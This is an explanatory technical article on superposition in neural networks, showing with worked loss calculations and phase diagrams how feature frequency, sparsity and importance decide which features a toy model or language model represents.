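# How training-data frequency and sparsity determine which concepts a neural network represents

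## Concepts, directions and the limited space in a network

A neural network is a program that learns its behavior from examples. A language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. In the process, it comes to represent many properties of that text, such as its language, its topic or whether the subject of a sentence is plural. It does not represent every property, and it represents some far more accurately than others. A network has limited space, and the statistics of the training data largely determine which properties it represents. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have examined how networks allocate this space mostly in small artificial models, where they can calculate the allocation, and more recently in language models.

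### Activations and directions

A network processes its input in layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each entry and passes each result through a fixed function. This function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Language models alternate these layers with attention layers, which carry information from one token to another (Levine, *Math for AI Safety*, 2026). A layer of width m has m activations, so its state on a given input is a point, or vector, in an m-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

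A concept is a property of the input that a person can name, such as "the text is in French" or "the speaker is lying". A feature is a property that a network may represent, whether or not anyone has a name for it. "Feature" is hard to define more precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic that most later work builds on. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" is as much a feature as "cat". If only properties that humans can understand count, the definition excludes a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network might use but no chemist has noticed. Elhage and colleagues leaned toward a third definition, that features are properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted it is slightly circular. This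 problem doesn't arise in a toy model, because the researcher generates the input and each of its coordinates is a feature by construction.

The working assumption in this field is that each feature has a direction: a vector that the feature adds to the layer's activations when it is active. The activations are then a weighted sum of directions, with the strength of each feature as its weight. Take a layer with two neurons and three features, and let "in French" have the direction (1, 0), "is a recipe" the direction (0, 1) and "mentions wine" the direction (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1. On a French recipe without wine, where the French feature is active at strength 1 and the recipe feature at 0.5, the hidden vector is

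h = 1 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) + 0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1, 0.5).

A later layer can read a feature back by taking the dot product of h with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. French comes out as 1 and recipe as 0.5, both correct. But wine comes out as 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0, as if the text were all about wine. This error is called interference. It occurs when an active feature changes the readout of another feature whose direction overlaps with its own. French and recipe do not interfere with each other because their directions are at right angles, so their dot product is zero.

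Some well-known evidence supports the assumption. Elhage and colleagues recall that in models that assign a vector to each word, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". But the assumption does not cover every case. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists quantities that language models encode along curves and concepts that spread over several dimensions. It is still an open question how common these exceptions are.

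### Frequency, sparsity, active count and importance

The frequency p of a feature is the probability that it is active on a given input. Its sparsity S is the probability that it is inactive, 1 − p. The active count E is the average number of features active on an input, which equals the sum of all the frequencies. One of the main experiments in *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses 10,000 features, each with a frequency of 0.005, so S is 0.995 and E is 50. A hundred features with a frequency of 0.5 would also give an E of 50, although none of them would be sparse. Adding another 10,000 features at 0.005 to the experiment would double E without changing any feature's sparsity.

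Importance, I, is the weight that an error on a feature carries in the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Elhage and colleagues multiply the squared error on each feature by its importance. In their example, a floppy-ear detector is very important to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart, while many other detectors matter very little. Papers use the term differently. Guo and colleagues give every feature the same importance to isolate the effect of frequency, whereas Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, rank features by frequency and treat that as their importance. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses the word for a feature's whole value in reducing the loss, which depends on how frequent the feature is, how predictive it is and how relevant it is to the task.

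If a toy model ignores a feature, its average loss grows roughly with the product of the feature's frequency p and its importance I. A feature with frequency 0.1 and importance 1 therefore adds about as much loss as one with frequency 0.001 and importance 100. "The text is in Welsh" might be a rare but important feature, since it seldom applies in a mostly English collection, but when it does, it affects the prediction of nearly every next word. Importance in this sense has no fixed relation to what people care about, so whether a speaker is lying can matter a great deal to a reader but barely change the probabilities of the next token.

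A common feature is more useful to represent than a rare one, because ignoring it causes errors more often, but it also interferes more often with the features that share its dimension. Guo and colleagues compare these two effects for a rare feature of frequency p that the model adds to a dimension already in use. The gain is of order p. The added interference is of order p², provided that the features are independent and that the ReLU filters out the interference from a single active feature, so that errors arise only when both are active. A feature with a frequency of 0.005 occurs once in 200 inputs and coincides with an equally rare neighbor once in 40,000. If the neighbor's frequency is 0.2, the two coincide once in 1,000 inputs, so the amount of interference depends heavily on which features share a dimension.

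### Why features outnumber dimensions

Liu and colleagues note that language models have to represent more than 50,000 tokens in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions, and tokens are only the most elementary features. Researchers have already extracted millions of candidate directions from these models' hidden layers.

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. For any fixed tolerance, their number grows exponentially with m. A classical lower bound due to Lloyd Welch implies that among 50,000 vectors of length 1 in 4,000 dimensions, at least one pair must have a dot product of about 0.015 or more in absolute value. Identical vectors would have a dot product of 1. An overlap of 0.015 is tiny, but the errors accumulate over all the features active at the same time, so they stay small when few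 features are active. If overlaps of this size are typical and their signs are random, the formula that Guo and colleagues use for this noise gives an error of about 0.03 in the readout of another feature when 5 features are active at strength 1, and about 0.11 when 50 are.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Levine illustrates this with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When two adjacent features are active at strength 1, the readout of either is 1.31 instead of 1, an error that is often tolerable. Shi and colleagues place three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If only one feature is active, the readouts of the other two are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero and recovery is perfect. But if all three are active at equal strength, the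 vectors cancel and the hidden state is the same as for an empty input, so no readout method can distinguish the two inputs.

For any given feature, training can end in one of three ways, which Elhage and colleagues saw side by side in a toy model with five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions:

- The model never learns the feature, and its vector has a length near zero. When features were active on most inputs, this happened to the three least important of the five.
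- The feature gets a dedicated dimension, at right angles to every other represented feature. The two most important features had this in the same run.
- The feature shares space in superposition. At a sparsity of 80% the four most important features formed two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the fifth still had no vector. At 90% all five formed a pentagon.

A network still represents a feature that is in superposition. The feature has a direction, just as a feature with a dimension to itself does, but its direction overlaps with those of other features, so its readout is noisier and depends on which others are active.

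A feature can have its own dimension without having its own neuron. Shi and colleagues take two features that lie along two neurons and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common in language models, but they do not by themselves prove superposition.

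### Zipf's law and the long tail

Features in real data differ enormously in frequency. For words the pattern has a name, Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who described it in the 1930s. The frequency of a word is roughly inversely proportional to its rank in a list ordered from most to least common, as *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) sets out. For an idealized vocabulary of 50,000 words, that gives the following number of occurrences per million words of text:

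rank 1: 88,000; rank 2: 44,000; rank 10: 8,800; rank 1,000: 88; rank 50,000: about 2.

Real word counts roughly follow Zipf's law. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. The top word occurs less often than the law predicts, and this deviation is regular. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* describes language as only near-Zipfian, with errors at both ends of the scale. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tested three exact versions of the law on more than 30,000 books, and the best version fitted just over 40% of them. Liu and colleagues counted the tokens that language models process, using four tokenizers on four datasets, and found a power law with an exponent close to 1 each time.

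In the idealized distribution, nearly all words are very sparse, since 49,000 of the 50,000 each occur fewer than 88 times in a million words. But together those 49,000 make up about a third of the text, so a model's loss would rise substantially if it ignored all of them, even though ignoring any one would have almost no effect.

There is less evidence about how often concepts occur than about how often words do. The largest direct count comes from images with captions. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, searched five training sets for 4,029 named concepts, mostly objects, scenes and actions, and found a long tail in every set, with a large share of the concepts rare. The same concepts tended to be rare in each set, even though the sets were created in quite different ways. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*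 (2025) reports that a few learned directions inside language models are active much more often than the rest, and that the rarest are active even less than a power law would predict. An abstract property like "the speaker is lying" is harder to count because no particular word marks it. It is reasonable to guess, without a measurement, that its frequency lies somewhere in the tail.

### How researchers tell whether a network represents a feature

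In a toy model, researchers can look up each feature's vector in the weights and measure its length. A length near 1 means the model represents the feature, and a length near 0 means it does not. Dot products with the other vectors then show whether the feature shares its space. Liu and colleagues applied this test to four families of open language models, treating each token as a feature, and found no token whose vector had zero length. On that measure, the models represent their entire vocabulary in superposition. The test works because every token has its own row in the model's output matrix. A concept such as "the speaker is lying" has no such row, so researchers have to look for it indirectly.

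One way to test whether a network represents a concept is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the network's activations. Levine gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "The keys on the table", where the probe uses the activations on the last word to predict whether the subject is plural. Shi and colleagues construct a case with two features in one dimension, where a linear probe never explains more than half of a feature's variance, however rare the feature is. A decoder with a ReLU recovers rare features almost perfectly in the same case, so a low score on a linear probe is weak evidence that a feature is absent. A high score shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

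To test whether a network uses a direction, researchers change the activations along it and observe the output. Adding a "plural" vector to the example should make "are" more likely relative to "is". In the best-known success that Levine describes, a single direction in each of several chat models predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off. However, researchers need a candidate direction before they can intervene. In a crowded space, changing the activations along one direction also changes the readouts of its neighbors, so the labeled feature is not always the cause of a change in behavior.

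A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions without being given a list of concepts, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. People or other models then try to describe what each direction responds to. These directions are often easier to interpret than single neurons, but they can mislead. According to Shi and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder may split one feature of the network into several, and autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting point score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A direction that people can describe well may also play no part in the network's computation.

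A sparse autoencoder also learns from data, so it can miss rare features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which provides artificial test data with known true features, notes that very rare features are difficult for an autoencoder to learn and that very frequent ones dominate its loss. If a rare concept is missing from an autoencoder's directions, the network may never have learned it, or the autoencoder may have dropped it for much the same reason a small network would.

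## The smallest case: two features competing for one dimension

With two features and one dimension, there are few possible allocations, and a short calculation gives the loss of each. Comparing these losses shows which combinations of frequency and importance lead a model to share the dimension between the features and which lead it to drop one. The calculation uses the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which later work has mostly kept with small changes.

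### The model

The model compresses a list of n feature strengths, x, into m dimensions and then tries to restore the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each strength in x is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The matrix W has one column Wᵢ for each feature, which is the feature's direction. To read feature i back, the model takes the dot product of h with the same column and adds a learned constant bᵢ, the bias. The ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

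L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

If the model ignores a feature, the bias supplies the feature's average strength as a fixed guess. If a feature is in superposition, a slightly negative bias removes small amounts of interference.

Without the ReLU, the model is linear and superposition never pays. For normally distributed inputs, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier analysis of linear networks and arrive at a loss with two parts:

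L ∼ Σ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)², where the second sum runs over all pairs i ≠ j.

The first part falls to zero as every vector approaches length 1, and they call this gain the feature benefit. The second part is interference, which grows as directions overlap. For two equally important features in one dimension, each vector is a single number, w₁ or w₂, and the expression simplifies to (w₁² + w₂² − 1)² + 1. Its minimum is 1, which is also the loss from keeping one feature perfectly and ignoring the other. A mixture of the two can match this loss but not lower it. If one feature is more important, it is best to keep only that one. In general, the linear model keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* that this amounts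 to computing principal components, the directions along which the data vary most.

The ReLU also allows the two features to share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], with no bias. If feature 1 is active alone at strength 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the readouts are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns the −0.8 into zero, so both outputs are correct. If feature 2 is also active, at strength 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.5. Errors therefore occur only when both features are active. In a linear model, the −0.8 would remain, and every active feature would cause an error in the other's output.

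Elhage and colleagues sort the loss by the number of features active at once. With two features of frequency 0.05, 90.25% of inputs have neither feature active, 9.5% have exactly one and 0.25% have both. As sparsity rises, inputs with a single active feature account for nearly all of the loss, and on those inputs negative interference adds no loss. Positive interference does, but a negative bias can reduce it. Chen and colleagues calculated the reduction for the limiting case in which every input has exactly one active feature. If two directions have a positive dot product c and the bias is −β, the interference adds a term proportional to (c − β)³/c to the loss, which disappears once β reaches c. For neighboring corners of a regular pentagon, c is 0.31, and a bias of −0.1 removes about 70% of the term. However, the same bias also lowers the readout by 0.1 when the feature itself is active.

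### Trained models

This explains why the model in the five-feature runs described earlier kept two features when all were dense, four at 80% sparsity and five at 90%. A plane can hold at most four vectors without any two having a positive dot product, and those four must form two opposed pairs at right angles. In m dimensions the limit is 2m. Adding a fifth feature to the plane forces at least one pair to have a positive dot product, so the fifth is worth representing only when features are even sparser.

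Elhage and colleagues ran a larger version with 20 features in 5 dimensions and gave feature i an importance of 0.7 to the power i, so the last feature was about a thousandth as important as the first. On dense data the trained model behaved like the linear one. It gave the five most important features a dimension each, with zero bias, and output only the average values of the other fifteen. As sparsity increased, the less important features began to share dimensions, at first in opposed pairs, and later the most important ones did too. At high sparsity every feature was in superposition and the biases had turned negative. A model with 80 features in 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

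To isolate the choice for a single feature, they then trained models with two features and one dimension. They fixed the importance of feature 1 at 1 and varied that of feature 2 from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the frequency, which was the same for both features, from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. The resulting phase diagram shows which solution occurs under which conditions. In one region the model doesn't represent feature 2, in another it represents only feature 2, and in the third it represents both features in the same dimension. They also drew a theoretical diagram by calculating the loss of W = [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1] and marking the lowest.

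### Calculating the boundaries

Anyone can redo the theoretical map by hand. Suppose the model gives the dimension to feature 1, so W = [1, 0]. Feature 1 comes back exactly. For feature 2 the best fixed guess is its mean, p₂/2, and the remaining error is its variance. The square of an evenly spread number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, so the mean square of feature 2 is p₂/3 and

cost of ignoring feature 2 = I₂ (p₂/3 − p₂²/4).

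Now let the features share, with W = [1, −1]. Errors occur only when both are active, which has probability p₁p₂. The output for the stronger feature is then too low by the strength of the weaker one, and the output for the weaker one is zero. Both errors therefore equal the smaller of the two strengths, whose square averages 1/6, and

cost of sharing = p₁p₂ (I₁ + I₂)/6.

Guo and colleagues derive the general form of both losses. For any distribution of active strengths, ignoring a feature produces a loss equal to its variance, and sharing the dimension produces a loss proportional to the probability that both features are active. If the features are not independent, that joint probability replaces p₁p₂.

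Let both features have frequency p, with importances 1 and r. Sharing beats ignoring feature 2 when p²(1 + r)/6 is less than r(p/3 − p²/4). Dividing by p and collecting terms gives

p < 2r/(1 + 2.5r).

If the two features are equally important, sharing the dimension gives a lower loss than ignoring one feature when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.031 from ignoring a feature and 0.003 from sharing. At p = 0.5, the losses are 0.104 and 0.083, so sharing is still better, but at p = 0.8 they are 0.107 and 0.213. If feature 2 is more important, the alternative to sharing is to drop feature 1, and sharing is better when p < 2/(r + 2.5).

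| Importance of feature 2 (feature 1 = 1) | Sharing is best below p = | Above that frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | the model drops feature 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | the model drops feature 2 |
| 1 | 0.57 | dropping either costs the same |
| 2 | 0.44 | the model drops feature 1 |
| 10 | 0.16 | the model drops feature 1 |

The sharing region is widest when the two features are equally important. When they are not, sharing can cause frequent errors on the more important feature in order to represent the less important one, which reduces the total loss only if the two rarely occur together. At each boundary, the loss curves of two different solutions cross, so the best length for a vector jumps between 0 and 1 instead of changing gradually.

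The same formula explains much of the run with 20 features. The sixth feature adds the least error when it shares a dimension with the fifth, the least important feature that has its own. The sixth is 0.7 times as important as the fifth, so the model should start representing it once p falls below 0.51. The seventh then pairs with the fourth below 0.37, the eighth with the third below 0.24, the ninth with the second below 0.14 and the tenth with the first below 0.07. At a frequency of 0.2, only the two most important features should still have dedicated dimensions. This fits the trained models, in which sharing began among the less important features and reached the most important ones last.

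Elhage and colleagues made a second diagram for three features in two dimensions, varying the importance r of one "extra" feature relative to the other two. The extra feature can form an opposed pair with one of the others, or the others can pair up and leave it a dimension to itself. With the losses above, the extra feature joins a pair when r is below 1 and p is below 2r/(1 + 2.5r). When r is above 1, it has its own dimension at every frequency, and the other two share one when p is below 0.57. With only one dimension available, a feature ten times as important as its competitor still had to share when p was below 0.16, so whether an important feature shares also depends on whether less important ones can share instead. The theoretical diagram omits the triangle, in which all three directions are 120 degrees apart. For three equal features with vectors of length 1 and no bias, the triangle's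 loss is 3p²/8 + p³/8, slightly more than the p²/3 for one pair and one dedicated dimension, so the omission makes no difference in that case.

### The aligned solution

The calculation so far allows only vectors of length 0 or 1. *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS* (Gerraty, 2023) lets the lengths vary and solves the case of two equally important features exactly, for a model without a bias. The opposed pair is still a solution, with vectors slightly longer than 1 to make up for the interference. In another solution, both features point the same way, each with a weight of about 0.71. The model then outputs half the sum of the two strengths for each feature, so the outputs reflect the total activity but not which feature it came from.

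Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, had already described this solution in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, and called it the "confused feature" regime. It occurs at low sparsity when both features are important. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realized it was possible without correlated features.

In Gerraty's calculation, the best solution switches from aligned to opposed at a sparsity of about 0.418, or p = 0.582, very near the 0.571 found above. The two values are close because the calculations differ only in that the opposed pair can now lengthen its vectors, which lowers its loss a little. The aligned solution's loss is p/3 − p²/4, exactly the loss from ignoring one feature and guessing its mean. Both solutions are local minima at every sparsity below 1, meaning that any small change to the weights increases the loss. Training can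 therefore end in the worse of the two, which is a good reason to train several models for each point of a phase diagram.

The exact boundary also depends on how strong features are when active. Shi and colleagues consider the same pair with features that are either fully on or off, and find that sharing gives a lower loss when p is below 1/2. Their comparison assumes the model outputs zero for the feature it ignores. If it outputs the mean instead, the loss is p − p² for ignoring a feature and 2p² for sharing, which moves the boundary down to 1/3.

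### When one feature is much rarer than the other

Both phase diagrams give all features the same sparsity, so they say nothing directly about a rare concept competing with a common one. The two cost formulas do cover that case. Dividing both by p₂ shows that sharing is better than ignoring feature 2 when

p₁ (I₁ + I₂)/6 < I₂ (1/3 − p₂/4).

As p₂ approaches zero, the last term vanishes and the condition becomes p₁ < 2I₂/(I₁ + I₂), which does not depend on p₂. Ignoring a rarer feature adds less loss, but so does letting it share the dimension, because it is active at the same time as its partner less often. If the two features are equally important, including the rare one lowers the loss unless its partner is always active.

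When feature 1 has a frequency of 0.2 and p₂ = 0.01, the loss is 0.0033 if the model ignores feature 2 and 0.0007 if the two features share the dimension. At p₂ = 0.0001, both losses are about a hundred times smaller, and sharing is still better by a factor of five. In this model, rarity alone does not exclude a feature from the best solution, although the gain from including it shrinks in proportion to p₂. Low importance can exclude a feature, though. If feature 2 is a hundredth as important as feature 1, sharing is better only when feature 1 has a frequency below about 0.02, however rare feature 2 is.

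This result, like the earlier comparison of gain and interference by Guo and colleagues, depends on an empty place opposite an existing feature. Once those places are full, the cancellation no longer holds. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features, each with a frequency of 0.05, arranged in a regular pentagon, and then changed the frequency of one. The other four moved away from it when it became more common and closer when it became rarer. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed into two opposed pairs and the rare feature was no longer represented.

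A rough calculation shows why. In the regular pentagon, each neighbor of the rare feature, even when active alone, produces a false readout of 0.31 times its strength. Without a bias, the two neighbors together add about 0.003 to the average squared error on the rare feature, however seldom that feature occurs. Representing the feature removes at most p₂/3 of the error from missing it, which is less than 0.003 once p₂ is below about 0.01. A negative bias would change these numbers, but the added error no longer shrinks along with p₂. In toy models with 10,000 features, where many directions overlap, Guo and colleagues likewise find that rare features are the last to be represented.

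Weight decay, a common loss term that penalizes large weights, also makes a network less likely to represent rare features. A blog post, *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization*, repeats the two-feature diagram with a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. As λ rises, the network increasingly encodes one feature instead of two, and when both λ and sparsity are high it sets both weights to zero. The penalty on a feature's vector doesn't depend on how often the feature occurs, but the benefit of representing the feature is proportional to its frequency. For a single feature without a bias, under the loss used here plus the penalty, the best squared length is 1 − 3λ/(2pI), and the vector is zero when p is below 1.5λ/I. With λ = 0.01 and an importance of 1, the model drops any feature with a frequency under 0.015, even if it has an empty dimension available.

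### Why a very common feature can lose its place

The error from ignoring a feature rises with its frequency p until p = 2/3, then falls. The variance p/3 − p²/4 is 0.111 at that peak and 0.083 at p = 1, the same value as at p = 1/3. A feature that is always active still varies in strength, but a constant bias equal to its mean approximates it fairly well. If features are only on or off, the error falls to zero at p = 1, because a constant bias reproduces the feature exactly. For instance, a model trained on almost entirely English text could treat "the text is in English" as a constant with very little error.

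Suppose two equally important features have frequencies of 0.95 and 0.4. The loss is 0.091 if the network ignores the more common feature, 0.093 if it ignores the less common one, and 0.127 if the two share the dimension. The network therefore does slightly better by dropping the feature that is present in 95% of inputs.

Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, observed this effect in trained models. Jain trained models on five features in two dimensions, giving each feature a different sparsity and repeating every case with eight random starting points. No model represented all five features, and most represented three or four. In a larger test with 80 features in 20 dimensions, the norm of the weight matrix was 7.55 with uniform sparsity and between 4.98 and 6.6 with uneven sparsity. The square of this norm is roughly the number of represented features,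 which gives about 57 features with uniform sparsity and 25 to 44 with uneven sparsity. This does not prove that the unevenness caused the difference, since the average frequency may also have differed between the runs.

The model represented the fewest features when the most important ones were also the most common. Those features received dedicated dimensions, and the rest shared dimensions or were not represented. When the most important features were the rarest, every represented feature was in superposition. The loss from sharing, p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂)/6, predicts this difference. A rare feature seldom occurs with its partner, so giving it a dedicated dimension reduces the loss only slightly, even if the feature is important. Jain concludes that importance contributes more than sparsity to whether a feature gets a dedicated dimension. That ranking is hard to reconcile with the runs where the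 important features were rare, since importance varied there too and no feature had a dedicated dimension.

Jain was surprised by the case in which all features had the same importance and only their sparsity varied. The models left out the most common features and represented the rarer ones. One reader of the post suggested that common features take up space that several sparser features could share, and another suggested that the bias absorbs a feature that is nearly always present.

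The loss formulas indicate that both are right. Suppose five equally important features have frequencies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and there are two dimensions, each of which can hold either one feature or an opposed pair. The allocation with the lowest loss drops the feature at 0.9, pairs 0.7 with 0.1 and pairs 0.5 with 0.3, for a total loss of 0.171. The best allocation that keeps the most common feature has a loss of 0.191. If the model has no bias, so that an ignored feature always comes out as zero, the best of these allocations drops the rarest feature instead. The bias reduces the loss from ignoring the common feature, while that feature's high frequency increases the loss from pairing it with any other.

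Jain objected that the bias should then have had the same effect in the other cases, where importance varied and the model still represented the most common features. But the result is sensitive to importance. In the example, if the importance of the most common feature is raised from 1 to 1.25, the model gives that feature its own dimension and drops the features at 0.7 and 0.1 instead.

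## How a fixed number of dimensions is divided among features

Comparing candidate arrangements one by one works for two features and one dimension, but the number of arrangements grows quickly as features are added. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues instead treated a layer's dimensions as a fixed total to be divided among features. They derived a general rule for the division and analyzed a small model in which a formula gives each feature's share.

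### Capacity

The capacity of feature i is the fraction of a dimension that the feature takes up:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and any overlap with another feature lowers it. A feature with a zero vector has a capacity of 0 by convention. Shi and colleagues show that capacity is the same quantity that Elhage and colleagues had defined in a different form and called feature dimensionality.

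In the earlier example with the directions (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for recipe and (0.6, 0.8) for wine, French has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.36) = 0.74, recipe 0.61 and wine 0.50. These add up to 1.85, slightly less than the two dimensions available. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total cannot exceed the width m. Five features arranged as a regular pentagon in a plane reach this limit, with a capacity of 0.4 each, and so do two opposed features in one dimension, with 0.5 each.

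If the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between a feature and its dot-product readout. This readout does not include the ReLU, so capacity is a poor guide to accuracy in a network that has one. For example, two features with equally long vectors have a capacity of 0.5 each whether the vectors point in the same direction or in opposite directions, but a ReLU readout can tell the features apart only when the directions are opposite.

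### The marginal-value rule

The rule assumes that extra capacity for a feature never raises the loss, and that every division of capacity in which the shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to m can be produced by some weight matrix. If a little more capacity would reduce the loss more for "in French" than for "is a recipe", moving some capacity from "is a recipe" to "in French" lowers the total loss. At the optimum no such move remains, so every feature whose share is strictly between 0 and 1 has the same marginal value, −∂L/∂Cᵢ, equal to a threshold λ. The level of λ depends on the number of features and the number of dimensions.

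A feature's marginal value need not equal λ when its capacity is at a limit. It may be above λ if the feature already has a whole dimension, because its capacity can't increase further, and below λ if the feature has no capacity, because there is none to take away.

This explains why many features in trained toy models have a capacity of almost exactly 0 or 1. As a feature's capacity grows from 0 to 1, its marginal value moves through a limited range. When features differ widely in importance, most of these ranges lie entirely above λ, which gives the feature a capacity of 1, or entirely below it, which gives a capacity of 0. Only a feature whose range contains λ gets a capacity in between.

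Even then, sharing is optimal only if returns diminish, so that each increase in capacity reduces the loss by less than the one before. If returns increase instead, and two equally important features have half a dimension each, moving a little capacity to one feature makes further capacity more useful to that feature and less useful to the other. The loss therefore keeps falling until one feature has the whole dimension and the other has none.

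### A model with an exact solution

To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues used a network that computes a single number from its input,

y = Σ vᵢ xᵢ²,

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has m neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the output is the total of these squares plus a bias. With one neuron per feature, the network could compute y exactly. With fewer, some neurons have to mix features. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is the squared error in y. Writing nᵢ for the squared length of Wᵢ, and choosing the best bias, the average loss is

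L = (k − 1) Σ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)², where the second sum runs over all pairs i ≠ j.

The first part is the error in the coefficients of the squares. The second comes from products such as x₁x₂, which appear whenever a neuron squares a mixture but are not in the target.

The number k is the kurtosis, which is the average of x⁴ for a feature x with mean 0 and variance 1. It is 3 for a normal distribution and grows as a feature becomes sparser. If a feature has frequency p, its kurtosis is the kurtosis of its active strengths divided by p. For strengths spread evenly between −a and a, k is 1.8/p, so it reaches 3 at a frequency of 0.6 and 21 at about 0.086.

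Sparsity affects only the first part of the loss. At a fixed variance, the square of a sparse feature is usually zero and occasionally very large, so an error in its coefficient adds a lot to the loss. The product of two independent features has an average square of 1 at any sparsity. This is the same as the earlier comparison between a gain of order p and interference of order p², after dividing both by p².

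The importance vᵢ here is a coefficient in the target, whereas in the model of Elhage and colleagues it is a weight on the error. Ignoring a feature adds (k − 1)vᵢ² to the loss, so ignoring a feature with an importance of 0.5 adds a quarter as much as ignoring one with an importance of 1.

Rewriting the loss in terms of capacity makes it solvable. The interference that involves feature i becomes 2nᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1), and the marginal value of its capacity is 2(nᵢ/Cᵢ)², which depends on no other feature. All features that share space must therefore have the same ratio nᵢ/Cᵢ. Scherlis and colleagues reuse the symbol λ for this ratio, which makes the threshold in units of loss 2λ². With the best length for each capacity, the ratio is

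nᵢ/Cᵢ = (k − 1)vᵢ / (2 + (k − 3)Cᵢ).

It starts at (k − 1)vᵢ/2 when the feature has no capacity and ends at vᵢ when it has a full dimension. If k is greater than 3, the ratio falls along the way, so returns diminish. The solution is then:

- The network ignores the feature if vᵢ is below 2λ/(k − 1).
- The feature gets a dedicated dimension if vᵢ is above λ.
- In between, the feature shares space and Cᵢ = ((k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2)/(k − 3).

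If k is below 3, the ratio rises and returns increase, so the m most important features get a dimension each and the rest get none. If k is exactly 3, the ratio is constant and the outcome is the same unless features are tied in importance. If k is above 3, two features can both get a fraction of a dimension, but only if the more important one is less than (k − 1)/2 times as important as the other. That factor is 2 at k = 5 and 10 at k = 21.

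### Four features in two dimensions

This example has four features, with importances of 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and a width of 2 dimensions. The frequencies in the table assume that the features' strengths are evenly spread.

| k | Frequency | λ | Ignored if v is below | C for v = 4 | C for v = 1 | C for v = 0.5 | C for v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
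| 21 | 0.086 | 1.36 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.018 | 1.54 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

At k = 5, the two most important features each get a full dimension, which leaves none for the rest. This case lies exactly on a boundary, and with any more sparsity the second feature would share its dimension with the third.

At k = 21 the first feature keeps its dimension, since 4 is well above λ. The second and third divide the other one. Their shares must add up to 1, so 20 × (1 + 0.5)/λ − 4 = 18, which gives λ = 1.36 and capacities of 0.70 and 0.30. The weights confirm this. In the shared dimension the two features have weights of about 0.98 and 0.64, and the neuron computes

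(0.98x₂ + 0.64x₃)² ≈ 0.96x₂² + 0.40x₃² + 1.25x₂x₃.

The target for these two is x₂² + 0.5x₃². Both coefficients come out slightly too small, and the last term is interference. The total loss is 1.97, compared with 5.2 if the network ignores the third feature. At k = 5, the same weights would give a loss of 1.63, compared with 1.04 if the network ignores the third feature.

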